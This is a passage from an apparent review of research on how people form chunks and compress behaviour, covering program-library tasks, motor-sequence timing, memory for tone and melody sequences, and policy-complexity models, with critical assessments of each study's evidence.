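Zhao and colleagues compared people's solution times with two measures from a computer model that added each solved pattern to its library. Patterns took people longer when the model had to examine more candidate programs (r = 0.82). The length of the shortest program did not reliably predict solution time (r = −0.20). The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from finding a program rather than from its length, which supports theories based on the effort of planning.

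But they measured length in basic shapes, as if people had no helpers. Someone who has saved the thick cross can use it in one step, however many shapes it contains. The number of steps people took, which counts a helper as one step, correlated with solution time at 0.89. Part of this correlation is inevitable because every step takes time. Still, the result gives little reason to dismiss description length when the description can use the person's own library of helpers.

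### Compressing the past or the future

A person deciding what to save doesn't know which patterns will come next. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, distinguish two ways of choosing. The person can save the pieces that would most shorten the programs written so far (retrospective compression), or the pieces they expect to shorten the whole set of programs, including those still to come (prospective compression).

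Both use the same score for a set of helpers H:

U(H) = Σ |h| × occ(h),

where |h| is the number of basic shapes in helper h and occ(h) is the number of programs that contain it, leaving out cases where it is only part of a larger helper. A helper made from four shapes that appears in three programs scores 12. For retrospective compression, the programs are the solutions to past patterns. For prospective compression, the score is an average over the future patterns that the person considers possible.

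People can't realistically calculate either score exactly. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding even the single best helper for a known set of programs is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the set grows. Proponents of any theory of this kind can therefore claim at most that people come close to the best choice.

The researchers used the Pattern Builder task with two sequences of patterns. The first is the 14-pattern sequence that Zhao and colleagues used, and the 30 participants appear to be the same people as in their study. Most of its patterns build on earlier ones. The second pattern adds a square to the first, and the third is the inverse of the second. So saving each finished pattern is a good strategy here, and retrospective compression does well.

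In the second experiment, another 30 people solved 16 patterns, arranged in four groups of four. The patterns in each group shared a hidden piece. One was the piece with a basic shape added, another was the piece with a shape subtracted, another was the overlap between the piece and a shape, and another was the inverse of the piece with a shape added. The finished patterns were of little use for making one another, so people did better if they saved the hidden piece, which was never itself a target.

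People solved 82 percent of these patterns. In both experiments, their solutions stayed at around four steps even as the patterns became more complex:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New helpers per pattern | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Steps that people took | 3.93 | 4.51 |
| Steps needed without helpers | 8.64 | 9.56 |

Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared people with six models. Three could not finish both sequences: one with no library, one that saved only finished patterns, and one that saved pieces at random. The other three were a model of retrospective compression and two versions of the language model GPT-5.2, one with a record of earlier patterns and one without. They included the language model to represent a general preference for regular shapes.

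The researchers then measured how much each library would shorten the programs for the full sequence. In the first experiment, people's helpers would shorten them about as much as those from retrospective compression, and both came close to the best library possible in hindsight. In the second, people's helpers would shorten the programs more than any of the three models' helpers, and they stayed close to the hindsight library. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people save pieces to shorten future tasks.

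The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The key comparison is shown as curves, with no statistical test. The main text gives the sample as 30 people per experiment, but an appendix gives it as 26 and 25 after exclusions. More participants alone wouldn't solve the problem, because everyone in an experiment saw the same patterns in the same order. The result of the second experiment therefore depends on one sequence with four hidden pieces. If those pieces were eye-catching shapes, people might have saved them without thinking about the future. The comparison with GPT-5.2 addresses this only to the extent that the same shapes stand out to the model and to people.

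The human library in the comparison was also pooled from many participants, while the retrospective model had no group to pool from. For each pattern, the researchers took the helpers that participants had created most often, up to the average size of a library. They did this to filter out mistakes and idle clicks, but it could also make the group look more farsighted than its members. If each person saves one good helper and several useless ones, and only the good helpers are the same from person to person, the pooled library will contain mostly good helpers.

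The researchers also did not build a model that predicts future patterns, so they support prospective compression only by ruling out alternatives. A retrospective learner that found different solutions might save the hidden pieces too. Once someone has solved two patterns from a group, the hidden piece has already appeared twice, so saving it shortens the programs for past patterns as well as future ones. A better test would look at the first pattern in each group, before the new piece has repeated. If people learn to anticipate, they should save the piece after that first pattern more often in the fourth group than in the first.

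If people do save pieces this way, whether an observer can identify a saved piece will depend on when the recording stops. After the first pattern in a group, the person has already saved the hidden piece for later, but including it would not shorten a description of their work so far. An observer who watches the whole group can recover the piece from the repetition. But if the person guessed wrong and the piece never comes up again, it will look just like a subroutine that someone called only once.

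## Timing experiments on practiced movements

In experiments on practiced movement, people carry out the actions themselves, often hundreds of times, rather than writing subroutines for a robot as in the programming studies. Because there is no written record of which actions belong together, researchers infer the grouping from timing.

### Reading chunks from pauses

The method grew out of experiments on finger sequences by David Rosenbaum and colleagues in the 1980s and Willem Verwey in the 1990s. The idea is that a person needs time to retrieve and prepare a chunk, but can then run through its movements quickly. According to *The stuff that motor chunks are made of*, the main sign of a chunk is a fairly slow response followed by several fast ones. Researchers also look for clusters of errors at the edges of chunks, where the person has to retrieve the next one.

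For example, suppose someone types eight keys from memory, with the fingers numbered from 1 (thumb) to 5 (little finger). The table gives invented times in milliseconds.

| Press | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finger | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gap before the press, early in practice | – | 130 | 120 | 260 | 140 | 210 | 130 | 125 |
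| Gap before the press, later in practice | – | 78 | 72 | 156 | 84 | 126 | 78 | 75 |

If any gap over 200 milliseconds starts a new chunk, this person's first eight presses form chunks of three, two and three. With a cutoff of 250 milliseconds, they form chunks of three and five. The longest gap, before the fourth press, may not mark a new chunk, because that press repeats a finger, which has to release the key before it can press again. Before the sixth press, the person could have paused to think about what comes next, without having stored any chunks.

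Later in practice, every gap is 40 percent shorter. No gap now exceeds the 200-millisecond cutoff, so all eight presses count as a single chunk, although the rhythm hasn't changed. Studies that use a fixed cutoff can therefore report that chunks merge with practice when people have only become faster.

*Motor Chunking in Internally Guided Sequencing* (Bera, Shukla and Bapi, 2021) avoids a fixed cutoff by comparing each key press with the one before it. A significantly slower press starts a new chunk, and any other press continues the current one. This method also has a drawback, since someone who pressed every key slowly but steadily would appear to have one long chunk.

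*Control of automated behavior* (Abrahamse, Ruitenberg and colleagues, 2013) reviews better evidence that the slow and fast presses involve different processes. In the experiments it covers, a change affected one type of press more than the other. Moving the hand to a new position, or switching to neighboring fingers, slowed the presses within chunks more than the press that joined two chunks. Magnetic stimulation of the pre-supplementary motor area, a brain area involved in preparing movements, slowed the joining press more than the presses within chunks.

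People also become quicker to start a practiced sequence. *Basics for sensorimotor information processing* describes an experiment in which, on the first day, people took 62 milliseconds longer to start a sequence of four finger movements than to start a single movement. After eight days of training, the difference had disappeared, as it should if people had learned to prepare the four movements as one unit.

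Some pauses appear too early in practice to come from motor chunks. According to *Isoluminant stimuli in a familiar discrete keying sequence task can be ignored*, people learn a sequence as a series of places or words within tens of trials, but need hundreds to develop motor chunks. Yet in seven-key sequences, the fifth press is often slow from early in practice. *Skill in discrete keying sequences is execution rate specific* suggests that this pause may come from the limits of working memory, which holds about four items. In that case, the pause's position depends on how much the person can keep in mind, and it would fall in roughly the same place in any seven-key sequence.

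### Longer chunks as planning becomes affordable

One theory explains chunking by the computation needed to plan a smooth movement. Ramkumar, Acuna and colleagues tested it in *Chunking as the result of an efficiency computation trade-off* (2016), using two monkeys rather than people. The monkeys used a joystick to move a cursor from the center of a screen to five targets in turn, returning to the center after each, for ten movements in all. They practiced the same sequence for 51 days, with one completing 41,865 trials and the other 28,951.

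A chunk here is a stretch of movement between two halts, and a halt is a point where the speed drops below 5 percent of that trial's peak. The monkey can halt or keep moving at each of the nine points between movements, so it can divide the sequence in 2⁹ = 512 ways.

Longer chunks allow smoother movement, which Ramkumar and colleagues measured by how little the acceleration changes. But the number of possible movements to consider grows exponentially with the length of the plan. They therefore defined the complexity of a sequence with chunks of n₁, n₂, and so on up to n_K movements as

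C = Σ exp(nᵢ),

and reported its natural logarithm. The longest chunk largely determines the result:

| Movements in each chunk | log C |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in each of ten chunks | 3.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.7 |
| 8, 1 and 1 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 |

The theory predicts that a beginner will use many short chunks, make each one smoother, and combine them only when practice has made longer plans require less computation. One monkey followed this pattern: its movements became smoother at about the same complexity for the first half of training, and then its chunks became longer. The other monkey also halted less often by the end of training, but the complexity of its movements did not rise appreciably. Ramkumar and colleagues consider both monkeys economical, because their movements were less complex than those of simulated learners that ignored how much computation their movements required (p = 0.002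 and p = 0.01).

The theory is hard to refute if both patterns count as support for it, especially when nobody has measured the effort of planning. The exponential formula and the drop in effort with practice are both assumptions. The monkeys also didn't choose their chunks particularly well. Chunks of 3, 3, 2 and 2 movements have the same complexity as chunks of 2, 2, 3 and 3, but one order may allow smoother movement than the other. The monkeys showed no preference for the smoother orders and instead improved the movements within their chunks.

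Neither monkey came to perform the whole sequence as one chunk. Average complexity stayed at about 50 to 60 percent of the value for a single chunk. Description length does not easily explain this, because the shortest record of thousands of identical trials would define all ten movements as one subroutine and call it once per trial. The effort of planning explains the remaining halts more easily, and so might the food the monkeys received after every return to the center.

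### Chunking to save time

Wu, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off*, had participants follow on-screen instructions to press one of four keys, called A, B, C and D here. If B usually follows A, a person who treats AB as a chunk can prepare to press B before the instruction appears. This makes the response faster but leads to mistakes when another key follows A.

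Their model starts with the four single keys as its chunks. It finds the pair of chunks that occurs together most often and joins them if this reduces

L = w·RT + (1 − w)·Err,

where RT is the average response time, Err is the error rate, and w is the weight on speed. With w = 1, only speed matters. Suppose a new chunk lowers RT by 0.2 units but raises the error rate by 0.1. It is then worth having if 0.2w is greater than 0.1(1 − w), which means that w must be above one third. So a person in a hurry should form chunks that a careful person would reject.

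Both experiments had ten blocks of 100 presses: two to measure people's starting point, six for training and two for testing. In the first two and last two blocks, B followed A and D followed C 90 percent of the time, while C followed B and A followed D 70 percent of the time.

In the first experiment, which had 122 people after exclusions, one group trained on a random sequence, one on a sequence that always kept A and B together, and one on a sequence that always kept A, B and C together. In the test blocks, both groups that had trained with a chunk increased their use of AB by about seven more occurrences per person than the random group did. The group trained on ABC also used that chunk more. But if people had learned ABC as a unit, their times for B and C should have become more alike, and they didn't.

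In the second experiment, the 90 people left after exclusions all trained on the sequence with probabilities of 90 and 70 percent. Half were told to be fast and half to be accurate. The speed group responded about 82 milliseconds faster during training. In the test blocks, where both groups had the same instructions again, the speed group's use of the likely two- and three-key chunks had increased more than the accuracy group's.

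This is good evidence that time pressure affects how people respond to a predictable sequence, but weaker evidence that they form chunks. Someone who has learned only that B is likely after A, and who prepares for likely keys more eagerly when hurried, would produce many of the same fast responses. Wu and colleagues did not compare their model with models without chunks that work this way. They also excluded slow people from the fast group and inaccurate people from the accurate group, so the assignment to groups was no longer quite random.

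The chunks that save the most time also don't give the shortest description. With w = 1, the model assigns B a probability of 1 after A. A code based on that probability could not record the one time in ten when another key follows. People who chunk for speed give up information, much as they do when they simplify a policy.

### Teaching people a poor division

Experimenters can find out whether a pause comes from the sequence itself or from how a person divides it by teaching people different divisions of the same sequence. In a three-week experiment, 32 people first memorized chunks of two or three finger presses and then combined them into sequences of 11. Good divisions kept easy runs such as 1-2-3 together and put the breaks at awkward points, such as a repeated finger, while poor divisions broke up the easy runs. For each sequence, half the people learned a good division and half learned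 a poor one, so the difficulty of the movements could not explain a difference between the groups.

After the fourth day, nothing on the screen referred to the chunks. People still paused at the breaks they had learned, even in the last four days, when half of the participants could see all 11 digits and no longer had to remember the sequence. So the pauses were not caused only by the effort of recalling the next chunk. Errors were less informative, since early in training they did not systematically follow the taught chunks.

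People partly abandoned the poor divisions they had been taught. These divisions slowed them for the first two weeks, but the effect was no longer reliable in the last four days. Even then, their pauses resembled the poor division more than the good one. The analysis allowed gaps within and between chunks to shorten at different rates, so that a general increase in speed would not be mistaken for chunks merging. At the end, people still had about three breaks per sequence, the number they had learned. Eight others who learned the sequences without being taught any chunks also did not merge them into single units.

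An optimal code would depend only on what a person has to encode and how hard each part is to encode. If people settled on such a code, two people who practiced the same sequence equally often should end up with the same chunks, however they were taught. The lasting effect of the instructions is therefore evidence against the idea that people settle on the best code.

A person who already has a poor chunk doesn't have to define it again, which might justify keeping it for a while, but not for long. Suppose each key in a definition and each call to a chunk takes one symbol. Storing a whole sequence as a new unit then takes 11 symbols, and replacing four calls with one saves three symbols every time. After four performances, the new unit has saved more symbols than it took to store, and these people performed each sequence at least 40 times a day. Either they were not minimizing description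 length, or long units have some other disadvantage that this count leaves out, such as a limit on how many movements a person can prepare at once.

If a person's chunks persist and depend on how the person was trained, an observer may learn more about those chunks from the training than from the shortest description of the person's movements.

### Sequences that continue once started

If people store a sequence as one unit, they should sometimes complete it even when the situation no longer calls for it. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested this with 15 people who each played 270 rounds of a gambling game. In each round, players first pressed left or right to reach one of two slot machines. Each press led to its usual machine 70 percent of the time and to the other machine otherwise. Players then pressed left or right again, with either a 70 or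 a 20 percent chance of winning money, and these chances changed from time to time.

Suppose someone presses left, gets the blue machine, presses right and wins. In the next round, they press left again but get the red machine. The win on the blue machine is no reason to press right on the red one. Yet when people had just won and repeated their first press, they tended to repeat the second press too, even on the other machine. They didn't show this tendency if they had lost or had changed their first press. After a win, the second press was also faster when it completed the earlier pair than when it didn't.

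Dezfouli and Balleine compared two families of models. In one, people choose between single presses and whole pairs of presses at the start of the round. In the other, they decide again at each step, partly out of habit. The first family fitted better, with a probability of about 0.99 that it was the more common source of people's choices.

The result shows that people sometimes commit to both presses in advance, but not necessarily that they have stored the pair as a habit. Someone could also make the second press quickly by deciding at the start of the round to do the same again, then carrying out this plan without looking closely at the machine. In both cases, the second press depends less on the state, which is one way to reduce policy complexity.

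This creates a problem for anyone who infers goals one action at a time. A person who presses right on the red machine may have chosen that press before knowing which machine would appear, so it may not show a preference for that option. An observer who treats the two presses as a unit would avoid misreading it.

### When a target is not the end of a unit

The shape of a movement, like its timing, may be a sign of a unit. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2026), in *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements*, point out that long training makes people faster and smoother even on sequences they haven't practiced, so improvement on a sequence may have little to do with chunking it. They instead examined the shape of people's movements without extensive training. Twenty people completed each of six sequences 20 times, moving a fingertip through two large circles on a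 table and back to the start.

The researchers compared two models. In the flat model, a person plans the whole path before starting to move. In the hierarchical model, the person treats reaching the first two targets as one movement, then blends it into a second movement back to the start. The flat model applies the same penalty on effort to the entire path, so the turns at the two circles are either both sharp or both smooth. The hierarchical model can produce one smooth turn and one sharp one.

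Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel simulated the hierarchical and flat models with many settings to find the range of results each could produce on three tests of the path's shape. They then compared those ranges with the data from 120 combinations of person and sequence. On all three tests, 48 percent of the combinations fell within the hierarchical model's range and 9 percent fell within the flat model's. The figure rose to 69 percent when a combination could match either model on each test.

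They conclude that at least 48 percent of the movements show evidence of hierarchical planning. This seems too strong, because the hierarchical model can produce most of the shapes the flat model can, as well as many that nobody produced, and a model that can produce almost anything will cover more of the data. The researchers varied three settings in each model, but ran 1,008 simulations of the hierarchical model and only 306 of the flat one. They also did not fit either model to individual movements. The results do show that this flat model is inadequate, since many people combined turns in ways it could not reproduce.

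The first circle was a subgoal, because the instructions required people to reach it before going on. Yet the hierarchical model, which fits best, places this circle in the middle of a unit, so a movement can pass through a subgoal so smoothly that nothing marks it as one.

Chunks can also change while the subgoals stay the same. In the experiment by Bera and colleagues, 13 people used three keys to steer a cursor across a grid, passing through a marked subgoal. They had to repeat the first shortest route they found until they had completed it 60 times. Between the first and last ten successful trials, the average time per press fell from 358 to 257 milliseconds, and people's chunks became fewer and longer. Since the marked subgoal never moved, it can't explain why the chunks merged. The chunk patterns also differed from person to person.

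Many chunks probably just make movement fluent. A pianist who plays a C major scale with the right hand usually passes the thumb under after the third note. A slight delay there would reflect the shape of the hand, and the pianist need not be aiming for the third note. The people in Correa and colleagues' experiment did slow down at the places they later named as subgoals, but they still had new trips to plan, whereas someone who has repeated a fixed sequence thousands of times has much less left to plan.

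## Experiments on remembering sequences

A pause between two keypresses may reflect the shape of the hand more than what a person has stored in memory. Memory experiments reduce this problem by having people listen to a sequence and then testing how well they remember it. If people store sequences in compressed form, they should better remember sequences that have shorter descriptions.

### Patterns as small programs

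The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues propose that people store a sequence as a short mental program. Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, tested this with sequences made from two sounds, A and B. The programs have two instructions: "stay" plays the current sound again, and "change" switches to the other one. A program can repeat an instruction or a group of instructions any number of times, and groups can contain other groups.

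A program's length is a weighted sum of the number of instructions and the number of digits in its repeat counts. Weights of 2 per instruction and 1 per digit reproduce the totals that Planton and colleagues report. The table shows the count for two six-tone patterns. Both programs start from A, so an initial "stay" plays an A.

| Pattern | Shortest program | Instructions | Digits | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
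| AAABBB | Stay three times; do this twice, with a change of sound for the second round | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| ABAAAB | Stay, change twice, stay twice, change | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Extending the regular pattern to AAABBBAAABBB only changes "twice" to "four times" in its description, so the description's length is still 6. The theory therefore predicts that some patterns of 12 tones are easier to remember than some patterns of six.

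These program lengths can exceed the number of bits needed to record the tones. Any 16-tone pattern fits in 16 bits, one per tone, but the most irregular pattern that Planton and colleagues used has a program length of 23. The program saves memory only compared with storing a separate instruction for every tone, which would have a length of 32. So the theory is a claim about which regularities people notice and use.

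### Catching a wrong tone

In the main task, people heard one pattern over and over and had to respond when a repetition contained a wrong tone, such as an A in place of a B. Planton and colleagues combined response times and misses into one score in milliseconds, where a higher score means worse performance.

People can catch some wrong tones without knowing the whole pattern. Someone who has learned only that A nearly always follows A will notice when a different tone does. The researchers therefore calculated how surprising each wrong tone was, given the pattern's transition probabilities. The last column of the table shows how much the score rose with each unit of program length after controlling for this surprise.

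| Tones per pattern | Patterns | Correlation of score with program length | Rise in score per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10 | 0.98 | 52 ms |
| 12 | 12 | 0.63 | 24 ms |
| 8 | 35 | 0.62 | 11 ms |
| 6 | 31 | No reliable relation | 1 ms |

The effect weakens as the patterns get shorter, as expected if people compress only what they can't otherwise remember. Six tones are few enough to remember without compression. In a further experiment with eight-item patterns, program length also predicted performance when the items were visual (r = 0.76), so the effect is not limited to hearing.

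The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the ten patterns to range from very regular to very irregular, and many measures of regularity would produce a high correlation on such a set. In the most complex pattern, people caught only 41 percent of the wrong tones. People were also slower to notice a completely new sound in the more complex patterns, although this requires no memory of the pattern. That effect was only about a tenth as large, but it suggests that complex patterns take up attention in general.

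A sharper test compares patterns that other theories treat differently. Eight As followed by eight Bs make two runs of identical sounds, while strict alternation between A and B makes 16. The first pattern scores 6.3 and the second 16 on a measure of complexity based on runs, but both have a program length of 6. People did about equally well on both, and on the regular patterns with four and eight runs.

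Planton and colleagues also pooled the results for 88 auditory patterns and 113 people. After allowing for surprise, program length predicted performance better than runs, entropy, symmetry, a standard file-compression method, or "change complexity", which measures how much a pattern changes at every scale. Change complexity came closest, with a simple correlation with average performance of 0.81, against 0.82 for program length, so people may be responding to regularity at several scales without using anything like a program. The researchers acknowledge that they did not choose the patterns to distinguish between the theories, but they tested every suitable pattern at the two shortest lengths, and program length still predicted performance best.

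The theory's predictions improved when the program for every pattern had to keep runs of identical tones whole. The shortest program for ABBAAB is "stay, change", repeated three times, with a length of 5. It groups the tones as AB, BA and AB, which splits the double B and the double A. Keeping them whole raises the length to 9. People seem to group identical sounds first and only then look for repetition among the groups, so they can miss the shortest program. An observer who found that program would divide ABBAAB in a way that the listener probably did not.

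### Groupings and brain activity

In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023) asked people to draw brackets around the parts of each 16-tone pattern. The brackets closely resembled the groups in the shortest program for every pattern except strict alternation. The program for that pattern has a single group of 16 tones, but several people bracketed eight pairs.

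The brackets people drew are more direct evidence about structure than a detection score, and they mostly support an observer who relies on compression. But people drew them deliberately, and may have looked for a tidy division they had not used while listening.

The researchers also recorded brain activity with functional MRI, which locates it well, and magnetoencephalography, which times it well. As people listened to patterns they had learned, activity was higher for patterns with longer programs, but the response to a wrong tone was weaker. Al Roumi and colleagues had predicted both results, on the theory that people form stronger expectations about simple patterns. The same results would also follow if complex patterns were harder to learn, whatever form people stored them in.

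The location of the activity is more informative. The active areas included parts of the temporal, frontal and parietal lobes and the cerebellum. They overlapped extensively with the areas active during mental arithmetic, but much less with the areas for spoken or written language. This makes it less likely that people were just describing the patterns to themselves in words.

### Melodies and a growing library

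The language in these studies is the same for everyone and does not change with experience. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* adds a library of programs that people have used before, much like the subroutines that people reuse in written programs. Its programs describe melodies with operations such as "go up three steps from D", "repeat" and "reverse". The learner looks for the program π that minimizes

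L(π) = d(X, X̂) + β R(π | libraries).

Here X is the melody, X̂ is what the program plays, and d is the number of notes on which they differ. R is the length of the program given the person's libraries, and β is the weight on brevity.

A short program that gets a note wrong can have a lower total than a longer program that gets every note right. Suppose someone hears D, E, F, B. The program "go up three steps from D" plays D, E, F, G, which gets one note wrong. If an exact program is five bits longer and β is 0.5, the simpler program's total is 1 higher because of the error but 2.5 lower because of its length. The person should therefore remember D, E, F, G.

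The model has two libraries. The local one holds programs from the current melody and starts afresh with each new one, while the global one carries over between melodies. A program's length is the negative logarithm of its probability, so frequently used programs become short. At the start of a melody, when the local library is empty, a simplified version of the rule gives a program the probability

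P = (n + αH) / (N + α),

where n is how often the program already appears in the global library, N is the total for all programs, H is the probability of composing it from scratch, and α is the person's readiness to use new programs. The table shows the result for α = 1 and H = 1/1,000 (both invented).

| What the person learned before | Probability of the program | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
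| Nine uses of programs, four of them this one | 2 in 5 | 1.3 bits |
| Nine uses of programs, none of them this one | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |

The shortest description of a melody depends on the experience of the person remembering it. A phrase that takes little memory for one person to store can take much more for another, and someone with irrelevant experience can need more memory for it than a beginner. So an observer who sees only today's performance could use the wrong code and find the wrong units, even if the performer compresses perfectly.

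The model also limits how many programs a person considers and how far back they can revise earlier choices. Like the listeners who kept runs whole, they may settle for a longer program than necessary.

### What people did with the melodies

Ninety-six people each worked online with five melodies that used six notes. For each melody, they learned five segments of about 15 notes by pressing the keys shown on screen, playing each segment from memory after learning it. They then made up a sixth segment to continue the melody. When playing from memory, they got 46 percent of the notes wrong. Guessing would have got 83 percent wrong, and a model based only on which notes tend to follow which got 64 percent wrong.

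Many mistakes made the melody simpler. These were about five times as common as the next type, repeating earlier material. But the researchers defined simplification broadly. They examined stretches of every length and counted a simplification whenever a short program described what the person played better than any program described the original. A random slip can meet that condition, so the comparison would be more convincing alongside a count of simplifications in randomly altered melodies.

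People also slowed down where the two-library model predicted that one program would end and another begin. The end of a run of repeated notes also predicted slowing, but less strongly. As in other keypress experiments, some of the delay could come from finger movements, though the researchers shifted each melody up or down at random, which would have varied the keys people had to press.

The researchers fitted several models to each person's recall. The two-library model was best for 53 of the 96 people, a model with one library for 21, and a model with the same operations but no library for 17. Models that could only repeat notes or copy stored runs of notes were best for the other five. The two-library model also best predicted the endings that people made up. It was much worse at predicting who would make more errors in those endings, with a correlation of 0.23.

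These results are clearer evidence for programs than for path dependence. The researchers didn't compare people who learned the same melodies in different orders, and they leave that to future work. The study offers some indirect evidence about the libraries, but it is hard to interpret. People whose five melodies had more in common had a higher fitted α for the global library relative to the local one. The researchers take this to mean that these people relied more on the global library. In the model's formula, though, a higher global α favors new programs over stored ones, and a lower local α makes a person less likely to use the global library.

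### Repairing a memory instead of compressing it

People could remember regular sequences better, and simplify irregular ones, without storing anything in a shorter form, if they use long-term knowledge to repair faded memories. Psychologists call this kind of repair redintegration, and Norris and colleagues describe it with Bayes' rule:

P(item | faded memory) ∝ P(faded memory | item) × P(item).

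In their example, someone hears the word "lisp" but recalls "list". If "lisp" is three times as likely as "list" to produce the faded memory, but "list" is ten times as common, the odds favor "list" by ten to three.

People could also turn an irregular melody into a simpler one because they expect melodies to be simple. The best code gives more probable items shorter descriptions, so having a short code is equivalent to having a high prior probability. Simplifying mistakes therefore can't show whether people compressed the melody when they heard it or repaired it when they played it.

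Norris and colleagues point to an experiment by Botvinick and Bylsma that fits repair better than storage in chunks. People heard sequences of made-up words, among which ABABAB was common and ABBAAB and AABABB were equally rare. They later made more errors on ABBAAB than on AABABB. Swapping two neighboring items turns ABBAAB into ABABAB, so a faded memory of one is easy to mistake for the other. If people stored the sequences in chunks, there would be no reason to expect more errors on ABBAAB.

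A better way to separate the two explanations is to test whether a familiar chunk helps people remember the rest of the list, which should happen only if they compress the chunk. Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019), in *How does chunking help working memory*, give the example of the letters F, B, I, D, Q, B. If people store "FBI" as one unit, they should remember the last three letters better than if the list had begun I, F, B.

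Norris and colleagues ran this test in six experiments with 28 people each. In the first, people saw seven words, including up to three familiar pairs such as "oil can", while repeating "the" aloud to prevent rehearsal. On a recognition test, they were then right about 80 percent of the time for words in pairs and 73 percent for single words, however many pairs the list contained. The results for single words were about 20 times as likely if the pairs freed no room in memory for other words as if they did. More training on the pairs did not change the pattern.

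When people had to recall the words in order, they did remember single words better if the list had more pairs. But nearly all of the improvement was for a single word in fifth place in lists with three pairs. The pairs leave few places for such a word, so the improvement may not have come from free capacity at all.

In contrast, single words were easier to remember, in both recognition and recall, when the list contained familiar groups of three words (triples). In the recall experiments, the benefit was mainly for words that came after a triple. This makes sense if people store a triple as one unit when it arrives, because the room this saves can only help them store later words. A computer model that treated each triple as a single item reproduced the results well. Norris and colleagues suggest that recoding words into a chunk takes effort that is worthwhile only for larger chunks.

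Compression doesn't rule out repair, since someone who has compressed part of a list can still use long-term knowledge to repair it.

### Evidence that chunks free capacity

Thalmann and colleagues had already found that a familiar chunk in a list helps people remember the other items, mainly when the chunk comes early. In their first experiment, chunks of two and four words gave a similar benefit, which is some evidence against the idea that pairs are too small to be worth compressing. However, each word belonged to only one chunk, so people could remember the first word and recover the others from it. When different chunks shared elements, larger chunks took up more memory capacity than smaller ones.

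Norris and colleagues respond that the task was unusual. In the version they describe, people had to recall separate rows of items on cue, and a row could be a whole chunk. This may have encouraged people to treat chunks as units more than they would when recalling an ordinary list.

Norris and colleagues also discuss visual evidence from Brady, Konkle and Alvarez (2009). People briefly saw four circles, each with two colors, and then had to recall one of the colors. Some color pairs appeared more often than others. When a display included frequent pairs, people also remembered the colors in its *infrequent* pairs better, as we would expect if the frequent pairs took up less room in memory. With practice, people remembered more colors, but their estimated capacity stayed constant when Brady and colleagues measured it in bits, using a code that gave frequent pairs shorter descriptions. This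 is some of the strongest evidence for compression in memory, because the theory predicts the size of the improvement as well as its direction.

However, people may not need a compact code to free working memory capacity. *The Flexibility of Working Memory in Drawing on Episodic Long-Term Memory Representations* describes another possibility, called offloading, in which people leave familiar material in long-term memory. Someone who knows they can retrieve "FBI" from there may hardly need to hold it in mind.

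In *What's magic about magic numbers?* (2012), Mathy and Feldman define a chunk as "a unit in a maximally compressed code". They found that people remember digits better when the list contains steadily rising or falling runs. This definition makes the theory precise, but it also makes it true by definition that chunks give the shortest code. To test whether people actually form such chunks, researchers need separate evidence of how people group items, such as the brackets that people drew around tones.

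Memory for new patterns is harder to explain by repair, because people have no stored copy to consult. In *Chunk Formation in Immediate Memory and How It Relates to Data Compression*, Chekaf, Cowan and Mathy (2016) found that people could remember about three items from an unstructured list, and more as the list became more compressible. People had to discover these patterns on the spot, as they did with the tones in Planton and colleagues' experiments. They might still repair a faded pattern by assuming that it was regular. An experimenter could check this by playing a regular stretch of tones followed by an irregular one. If people compress the regular stretch, they should catch more wrong tones in the irregular one than they would if both stretches were irregular.

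## Choice experiments that measure policy complexity

In the memory experiments, people had to reproduce a sequence or notice an error in it. Everyday behavior also depends on remembering which action suits which situation. A bartender with forty regulars could learn what each one drinks or pour everyone the house beer. Pouring the house beer takes much less memory but disappoints some customers. Researchers who study policy compression ask how people trade reward for simplicity in cases like this.

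### The best policy for a limited memory

The average reward of a policy π is

V = Σ P(s) π(a|s) Q(s,a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. P(s) is how often a state occurs, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in that state, and Q(s,a) is the expected reward for doing so. Policy complexity is

I = Σ P(s) π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / P(a)],

where P(a) is how often the person takes action a overall. Someone who takes each action equally often in every state has a ratio of 1 throughout, so I is zero. One reason to treat I as a memory cost, given in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set size effects* (2024), is a theorem of Claude Shannon's. It implies that I is the smallest average number of bits that can carry the necessary information about the state.

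Lai and Gershman look for the policy with the highest V among those whose complexity stays within a person's capacity. The usual method is to maximize βV − I, where β is the weight on reward, while making the probabilities in each state sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. The quantity

βQ(s,a) − log [π(a|s) / P(a)]

must therefore be the same for every action that the person uses in state s. Rearranging gives

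π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp[βQ(s,a)].

The exponential term gives more weight to actions with high reward in the current state, and the P(a) term gives more weight to actions that the person takes often across all states. When β is close to zero, choices depend almost entirely on P(a), and when β is very large, they depend almost entirely on reward. The inverse, 1/β, is the extra reward that the person could gain with one more unit of information.

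P(a) depends on the policy, so the formula doesn't give the policy directly. The standard solution is to guess P(a), calculate the policy, use that policy to recalculate P(a), and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Without the P(a) term, the formula is a plain softmax, the most common choice rule in reinforcement learning. If the best policy uses every action equally often, P(a) cancels out and the two rules are identical, so only tasks where some actions are more useful overall can distinguish them.

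### When to ignore the state

Suppose picture X appears 80 percent of the time and picture Y appears 20 percent. Key A is correct for X and key B for Y. A correct press earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. Someone who always presses A earns 0.8 on average without looking at the picture.

To see when B becomes worth using, suppose the person presses it with some tiny overall frequency ε. According to the formula, the probability of pressing B is then about εe^(−β) for X and εe^β for Y, so the recalculated overall frequency is

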